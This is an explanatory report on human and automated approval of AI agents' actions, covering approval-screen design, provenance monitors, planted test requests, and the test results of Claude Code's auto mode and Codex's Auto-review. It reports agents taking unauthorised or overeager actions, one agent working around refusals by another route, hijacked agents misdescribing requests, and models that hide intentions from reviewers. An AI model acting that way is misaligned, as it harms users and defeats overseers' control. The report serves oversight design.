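Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the information. The two fullest screens contained identical facts, so the difference between them measures only the effect of organising them. After adjusting for the task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts may not have helped.

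In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two screens. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, which would keep people alert. In an office where almost every request is fine, people would probably approve a larger share of the bad ones.

The fullest screen takes 17 seconds longer than the shortest, which costs €0.19 of a clerk's time. If the study's results held for the finance department and 0.5% of payments were wrong, the higher catch rate would prevent an extra €3.08 of losses on a typical €2,000 payment. The clerk would also refuse more correct payments, at an average cost of €0.58. The fullest screen would therefore be worth using even if its benefit were a third as large.

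### The monitor behind the fourth screen

To state an action's combined effect, software has to know where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the tool calls an agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. Let L(*z*) be the set of sources behind a file *z*. When the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor ensures that

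L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ).

The new file therefore inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent used only part of the material. A file of totals also has the raw invoice rows as a source, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file as well as where the data came from. It then compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and returns "violation", "allowed" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

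In a test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It flagged 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions.

The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. It caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the record of which files came from which, and 16 without any accumulated history. When it could not compare actions with the user's instructions, it caught 30 and its false alarms tripled to 15. A general warning about "sensitive" actions is therefore a poor substitute for the restriction the user stated.

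The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open models and blocked both violations and unknowns:

| Model | Attack runs in which harm occurred, without and with blocking | Legitimate runs completed, without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 and 6 of 120 | 104 and 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 and 7 of 120 | 110 and 106 of 120 |

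These runs repeat 24 attack scenarios, so they cover much less variety than 120 separate attacks would. The monitor also depends on complete records. When some were missing, it caught only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking the cases it couldn't decide cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block the violations it can identify and sending undecided cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. This would reserve people's limited attention for the cases that need it.

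### What a request should show

The fourth screen followed four principles. It repeated the user's original restriction word for word, gave the exact action, stated its combined effect with earlier steps, and linked that statement to evidence that the reviewer could open. For one of the invoice agent's payments, a request could look like this:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Original restriction | "Pay only for goods that have arrived." |
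| Exact action | Pay €4,820.00 to Miller GmbH, supplier 318, for order 1187 |
| Combined effect | With Monday's payment of €4,300.00, the company will have paid for the whole order. The warehouse has recorded half of the goods. |
| Evidence | Links to the invoice, the order, Monday's payment and the delivery record |
| Reversibility | A clerk can cancel until 8:00 tomorrow. |

The payment passes every limit from earlier sections. The supplier is genuine, the amount is below the cap, and the order covers it. A clerk who saw only the second row would have no reason to refuse it. The third row gives the clerk a reason, but the clerk still has to decide whether to refuse, since the company may have agreed to pay in advance.

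The last row comes from Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners consider whether they can undo an action. The researchers recommend that approval requests say whether the action can be undone and how to recover from it. They also warn against adding too much information, since 42.1% of the people they surveyed sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, they are tired or there is too much of it.

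A request should also describe the action's effects in terms the reviewer understands. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, users saw a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

The statement of the combined effect creates a new risk, because a clerk may trust it when it is wrong. If the warehouse system were offline and the screen left out the delivery record, the payment would look fine. The screen should show "delivery record unavailable" instead of a blank. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice a false summary, and they say this needs to be studied next.

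A refusal can leave it unclear what the agent may do next. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals. A clerk who refuses a payment may want the agent to correct the amount and ask again, or may suspect fraud and want no further payments to that supplier. The screen could offer both choices, and the payment software would have to enforce any block on the supplier.

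### Binding the approval to the action

A reviewer judges only what was on the screen. Suppose the clerk opens report.csv, sees only totals, and approves sending it to the auditor. If the approval covers only the file's name, the agent can still replace the totals with the raw rows before sending the file, so the raw rows can leave the company even though the clerk checked carefully.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that each approval cover one exact action, which therefore has to include the contents of any attachment. The software can check for changes with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the action changes. It stores the fingerprint when the clerk approves and computes it again immediately before acting. If the two differ, it asks for approval again.

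The approval screen must also take its details from the record that the software will execute. If the agent writes the description instead, a hijacked agent can describe one payment and request another.

### Minimum review times

Shavit and colleagues asked whether minimum review times would keep people from approving actions without checking them. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This difference does not show that making people wait longer on the other tasks would have helped them, because the longer time includes correcting the code, and anyone who finds a problem has a reason to keep working.

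The four-screen study also suggests that time is not the most important factor. People using the organised screen were faster than those using the log, and did not approve more unsafe requests. A compulsory 30-second wait does not ensure that the clerk checks the request, because the clerk can spend the time reading email.

Review times are more useful as a warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the time reviewers have with the time a competent reviewer needs. If checking a payment properly takes three minutes and the clerk's median review time is ten seconds, the department knows something is wrong.

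The same paper suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. In the invoice case, the clerk could read the invoice and the order, then enter the amount due before seeing the agent's figure. Unlike a timer, this requires the clerk to open the documents. It helps catch wrong amounts but not invoices for goods that never arrived, so the clerk would need a similar step for deliveries.

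### Second approvers

If two clerks each catch 60% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

Two clerks who each catch 13.6% would together catch only about 25%, so a second inattentive reviewer is a poor remedy for the first.

The cost formula shows when a second approval is worthwhile. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, the first clerk leaves about 0.2% wrong. With a review cost of €2 and €0.60 for wrong refusals, the second review pays for itself above

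€2.60 / (0.002 × 0.6) ≈ €2,200.

In practice the threshold should be higher, because the misses are unlikely to be independent. Both clerks see the same screen, so neither can see information missing from it. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. Anthropic's experiment offers a hint of shared blind spots, although it paired a person with an AI model. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed.

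A second clerk is most useful when doing a different check from the first. One could compare the invoice with the order and the delivery, while the other looks at the supplier's history and recent changes to its details. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that organisations have to allocate oversight tasks explicitly and specify whether people work alone or in teams.

### Fewer requests

Asking for approval less often can catch more mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with every request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky-looking actions. The paper did not study real people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of the result.

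Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, four of them harmful and evenly spread. The user catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 they review and 5% after that. If they review all 200, they catch an average of 0.32 of the four harmful requests. If software instead selects the 40 riskiest requests for review and these include three of the four, the user catches an average of 0.51. Even if the selection included only two, the user would catch slightly more than by reviewing everything.

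Both results are poor, and any action for which the software doesn't request approval goes ahead without review. Reducing the number of approval requests is therefore safe only if limits already prevent the worst outcomes, as they do for the invoice agent's small payments.

### Measuring the reviewer with planted requests

Because approval rates and confidence say so little about whether reviewers catch mistakes, a deployer has to measure the share they catch. The finance department can do this by planting false payment requests among the real ones. Someone other than the reviewing clerk copies genuine requests and changes them, for example by raising an amount, repeating an invoice the company has already paid or substituting a supplier with a similar name. The payment software blocks every planted request, even if the clerk approves it.

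If the clerk catches 60 of 100, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096,

or roughly 50% to 70%. With 12 caught out of 20, the interval would be 39% to 81%, which hardly separates a good reviewer from a bad one. With 240 out of 400 it would be 55% to 65%.

Adding eight requests with planted mistakes a month to about 200 real requests gives nearly 100 test cases in a year. Planting more would measure the catch rate sooner, but it would also make mistakes more common, and people look harder when they expect to find them. Even at eight a month, planted mistakes are several times as common as real ones, so the measured catch rate is probably somewhat too high.

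As in the tests of limits, the department also has to count how many correct payments the clerk refuses. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two figures in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

*d*′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A clerk who catches 60% of wrong payments and refuses 6% of correct ones scores 1.81. A clerk who catches 80% but refuses 30% scores 1.37. The second clerk stops more wrong payments by being more suspicious of all payments, but is worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones.

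Across the four approval screens, *d*′ rises from 1.26 for the short description to 1.45, 1.60 and finally 1.77. This suggests that the fuller screens helped people distinguish safe from unsafe requests, rather than just making them more cautious. However, small differences mean little. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 bad and 100 good cases measures *d*′ only to within about 0.5 in either direction.

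Planted requests measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. A clerk who finds every wrong amount may never notice payments for missing goods. The department should report results separately for each kind of mistake, and plant a new kind whenever a real mistake gets through.

The planted requests may also keep the clerk alert if the clerk learns the results. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks became more relevant, though not more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

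Alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak, but it supports planting a few requests every week rather than running a large exercise once a year.

Skill can also decline over months. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, to help find growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors then found such growths in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before they began using it. Other changes could explain the decline, but a clerk who no longer processes invoices may also forget what a wrong one looks like. Processing a few invoices by hand each week would help keep up the skill, and repeating the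 planted tests would show whether that was enough.

Counting the clerk's justified refusals of real requests is an easy additional check. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of those, a month of 200 reviews has a 55% chance of passing without a justified refusal. For a whole year, the chance is less than 0.1%. If a year does pass without one, either the agent has become much more reliable or the clerk has stopped checking, and the clerk's responses to the planted requests show which.

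The measured catch rate also affects which payments should need approval. When the cost of wrong refusals is included, the cost formula gives a threshold of about €1,040 at a 50% catch rate, falling to about €740 at 70%, so the department's €900 is reasonable. If the catch rate dropped to 30%, the threshold would rise to about €1,730. Before exempting payments below that amount, the department should find out whether a better screen or a lighter workload restores the clerk's catch rate.

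## Using an automated reviewer in place of a person

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. It answers within seconds, and its catch rate doesn't fall as it reviews more requests. The main designs appear in two coding agents, as auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The two designs differ in which actions the reviewer judges and what information it receives.

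### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation, and Anthropic's March account of the design together give this sequence:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would bypass the reviewer.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without review. A few files are exceptions, such as those that hold Claude Code's own settings.
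3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually appear. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

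Anthropic also tested the reviewer with more and with less information. When it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen version sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer therefore can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

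Under its instructions, the reviewer must judge an action by what it would really do, whatever the command looks like, and treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. The default rules list actions to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared resources. Deployers can add their own prohibitions, exceptions and trusted destinations.

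Users can also set limits during the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks any attempt to publish code until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer learns of the ban by rereading the conversation at every check, so the ban can be lost when the software condenses earlier messages, as Yue's instruction about her inbox was. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who need a guarantee.

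### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Auto-review judges only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, most of which are requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes four steps:

1. The agent works inside its sandbox, where routine actions need no review.
2. When it needs something beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked web address or a file in another folder, it requests approval.
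3. Codex sends the request to a second agent.
4. The second agent approves or refuses the request and gives a reason.

The sandbox itself stays as strict as before. Some requests, such as permission to operate a desktop application, still go to the user.

Auto-review has more information than Anthropic's reviewer. It receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. This helps it check facts, such as who owns a computing job, but also exposes it to some of the same untrusted text that the agent reads.

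### What happens after a refusal

In both products, the agent receives a reason with each refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Of the 10,000 actions in the OpenAI snapshot, 720 had to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

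Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer refuses three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews.

In March, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached the threshold for refusals, because nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, Claude Code still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. A deployer who relied on repeated refusals to stop an overnight job now has to monitor refusals separately.

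A user can overrule either reviewer, within limits. In Claude Code, the user's message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. General permission to "force-push" is not enough. In Codex, the user can approve a single retry of one refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

### The vendors' own tests

Anthropic published results for auto mode in March 2026, and Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's results for Auto-review in April:

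| Product | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests from OpenAI staff's sessions | Approved 99.1% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Caught 90.3% |
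| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Caught 99.3% |

Auto mode's false-positive rate and its 17% miss rate come from different samples because dangerous actions are rare. A random sample of 10,000 actions might contain only a handful, too few to measure the miss rate. Anthropic therefore gathered 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. This sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. It is also small, so about nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

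OpenAI's 99.1% figure measures agreement with users, because the sample consisted of requests that users had approved. If some users clicked "yes" without reading, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues do not give their sample sizes. The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack and drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers consider most of the extra misses not serious.

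The table does not show that Auto-review catches more overeager actions than auto mode. OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic's came from real work, and real cases may be harder to recognise.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode catches about eight of them and misses two. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%).

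Most blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the reviewer is wrong about only one harmless action in 250. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are justified is

*h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*).

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
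|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Nobody has published the true share, and it surely differs between a programmer's test project and a bank's live systems.

Forty mistaken blocks are tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after each. They would be a bigger problem if a person had to review each one, because that person would see about five false alarms for every real danger and might start approving actions out of habit.

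The same arithmetic explains why auto mode has two stages. The first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions on its own but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, it would miss 0.7 dangerous actions and block 849 harmless ones. The second stage would remove about 809 of those false alarms but let through one more dangerous action.

### Later tests that Anthropic commissioned

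In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Among those, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

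In the second test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The reviewer can account for very little of Claude's result. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The difference within Codex is larger, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the improvement isn't all due to Auto-review.

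The test has other limits. The ten repetitions of a scenario aren't independent, so the 3/n rule for clean test runs must count the 72 scenarios, not the individual runs. This gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios that would succeed. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for its users but wants more independent confirmation.

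### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to deleting rows from a live company database.

At that severity or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity Anthropic tested.

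This is the only evidence here about harm in customers' actual work, and it favours the automated reviewer. However, it is weak because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, severe harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making the rate higher in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

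### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the next one.

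This kind of miss is hard to fix by adding rules about dangerous commands, because the same command can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current requirement that a user name the specific dangerous detail addresses the same problem, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the user's message names it.

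### Independent tests with vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tests this weakness directly with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and deleting branches of code. The sample consists of the agent's 253 actions that changed something.

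Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project and so never reached the reviewer. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests use very different kinds of work. AmPermBench contains only vague requests, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from its staff's ordinary work. A user who gives precise instructions should expect something closer to the lower figure. Skipping review of file edits makes sense when a version history can restore the old text, but not when an edit has an effect elsewhere, such as cancelling a colleague's job. Auto mode still skips review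 of most edits inside the project.

A second study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail. It tested recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions respectively. They blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at rates too similar to show that they could tell the two apart.

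For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that made them unauthorised appeared nowhere in the request or in the tool results. A user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated whose files, which environment and which component the agent could touch. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

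| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which making the reviewer stricter or more lenient can't do. It helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewer. Without the extra sentence, 91 runs had ended with unauthorised changes. When the agents repeated all the tasks with it, none of the 384 runs contained an unauthorised action.

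These are best-case figures, because the researchers took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong. The study also involved no attackers.

It is debatable whether the reviewers were at fault for the original misses, since nobody had told them about the restriction. But Anthropic's reviewer is supposed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, and by that standard it should have blocked the actions it missed. OpenAI's goal for Auto-review is different: to prevent serious or irreversible harm. The researchers also configured Codex to seek approval for commands inside the sandbox, which Auto-review normally never judges. Auto-review's 93% is therefore weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use of Codex.

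Codex's ratings show the effect of this difference in goals. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In the second run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Approving such actions may be reasonable when they affect the user's own files but is harder to defend when they affect someone else's.

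A more capable reviewer did not solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues reported that stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests. But when Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, the number of unauthorised actions missed rose from 77 to 82 of 84. A stronger Claude model missed one of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. On a different set of tasks, using the stronger Claude model raised the number of false alarms from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

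More information helped reviewers only once the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so the reviewer needs an earlier tool result to tell whose job it is. Across ten setups with nine models, reviewers that had the limits but not the tool results missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. Anthropic withholds these results to protect the reviewer from planted instructions, but this also makes some honest mistakes harder to catch.

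A command can have hidden effects even when the user explicitly asked for it. In two cases described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command deployed a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. The paper proposes first running each command in a sandbox and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. With the report, the typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

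### The dispute over replacing human approval

The argument for an automated reviewer is that the human checks it replaces are often weak or absent. People often approve routine actions mostly out of habit, and in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than people did. Many users had already switched the checks off or written very broad rules, and for them a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. It also spares people hundreds of decisions a day, so they can give more attention to the few that matter.

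Much of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. They chose the samples, decided what counted as dangerous and could choose when to publish. Anthropic did have outside companies design attacks and keep them secret, which is better than testing alone, but it commissioned the work. The two independent studies of vague requests found far higher miss rates. Their tasks were unusually hard, so the results don't refute the vendors' figures, but they show that those figures don't apply to every kind of work.

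The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. Both usually come from the same developer, and in Yang and colleagues' test Qwen Code used the same model for both roles. If the agent misreads a request, a similar model may misread it the same way and approve the result. Anthropic's 52 real actions should include some of these shared errors, because Claude models proposed the actions and a Claude model reviewed them. Synthetic cases may not, because the agent didn't make the mistakes in them. None of these tests measured how much a reviewer from another developer would help.

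An automated reviewer also gives no guarantee. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A payment cap, by contrast, gives the same result every time. Michael and Roesner add that such reviewers remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

It is also less clear who is responsible for a mistake. If a clerk approves a wrong payment, the company knows who decided and can ask why. If a model approves it, the user may blame the deployer's instructions for a vague request, the deployer may blame the model, and the developer can point to its published warnings. An organisation can reduce the confusion by naming a person who is responsible for the automated reviewer's settings and results. But where the law requires a person to be involved in the decision, naming someone would not meet that requirement.

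Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI says Auto-review can make mistakes, especially when someone is attacking it, and should complement a well-designed sandbox. In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands. They add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model's requests may look harmless and its actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

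The evidence supports using an automated reviewer where the realistic alternative is a distracted person or no check, but not where it would replace a person who reviews a few important actions with full attention. The comparison with 1,053 testers provides little evidence about such a person, and the vendors advise against replacing one.

### A reviewer for the invoice agent

The finance department's clerk should therefore keep approving the 200 or so payments a month above €900. An automated reviewer is more useful for the other 800, which now go out after the overnight hold unless someone happens to spot a problem. The reviewer can check them during the hold and refer suspicious ones to the clerk, so it delays only the payments it refers.

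Whether this pays depends on error rates that nobody has measured for invoices. Suppose 0.5% of the 800 payments are wrong, each loses €750 on average, the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones that the reviewer refers, and each referral costs €2.60, including the cost of wrong refusals. The two sets of rates for auto mode then give very different monthly results:

| Rates taken from | Wrong payments referred | Correct payments referred | Losses prevented | Cost of the clerk's reviews |
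|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests in March | 3.3 of 4 | 3 | about €1,490 | about €17 |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 1.2 of 4 | 254 | about €530 | about €660 |

In the first case the reviewer is clearly worth the money. In the second it loses money and more than doubles the clerk's workload, which would probably make the checks on large payments worse. The actual false-positive rate could well lie between the rates in these two cases. In Yang and colleagues' simulated banking and office-chat tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of authorised actions. At that rate, the reviewer in this example would wrongly refer about 96 of the small payments each month.

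The reviewer is more likely to judge payments correctly if the department writes down what the agent may pay for. "Pay only for goods that the warehouse has recorded as delivered, on orders that this department placed" would be a good start. The reviewer should also get the matching order and delivery entry from the accounting system, but not the free text of the invoice, because an outsider wrote it.

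Before relying on the reviewer, the department can run it for a month without letting it hold any payments and count how many correct ones it would have referred. The department can also plant the same kinds of false invoices it uses to test the clerk and measure what share the reviewer catches. Because a model doesn't tire or grow suspicious, the department can give it several hundred of these at once.

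## Changing an agent's permissions after deployment

A deployer may set careful limits at first, but users who keep getting the same approval requests tend to loosen those limits. In a joint guide, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries list "privilege creep" among the risks of agents, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. The term means a gradual build-up of access that nobody decided to grant as a whole.

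### How permissions widen unnoticed

By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules to skip approval requests, and many of these users allowed far more than a single command. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which runs any code it receives. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean nearly every rule-writer had such a broad rule, or only of those who wrote rules, which would mean about half did.

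The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off.

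These users probably didn't mean to grant so much. Someone who approves a script that counts lines in a file wants that script to run again tomorrow, but the saved rule covers every other Python script too and stays in force after the user has forgotten it. If auto mode suspends the rule, it applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Earned trust or complacency

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

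Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Some of its other findings fit that view. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people who knew the subject of their task well also delegated more. Each of their prompts led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

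Some experienced users also choose carefully where to delegate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each comment on a colleague's code himself before the agent sends it. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking every tool call when a session touches live systems. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

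Experienced users may interrupt an agent more often for reasons other than safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. New users also start with manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting. The users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

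People's own accounts point partly to complacency. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they supervise an agent less closely after it has worked reliably several times, which could be reasonable. But one interviewee worried about permissions at first and "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no better than others at fixing hidden defects.

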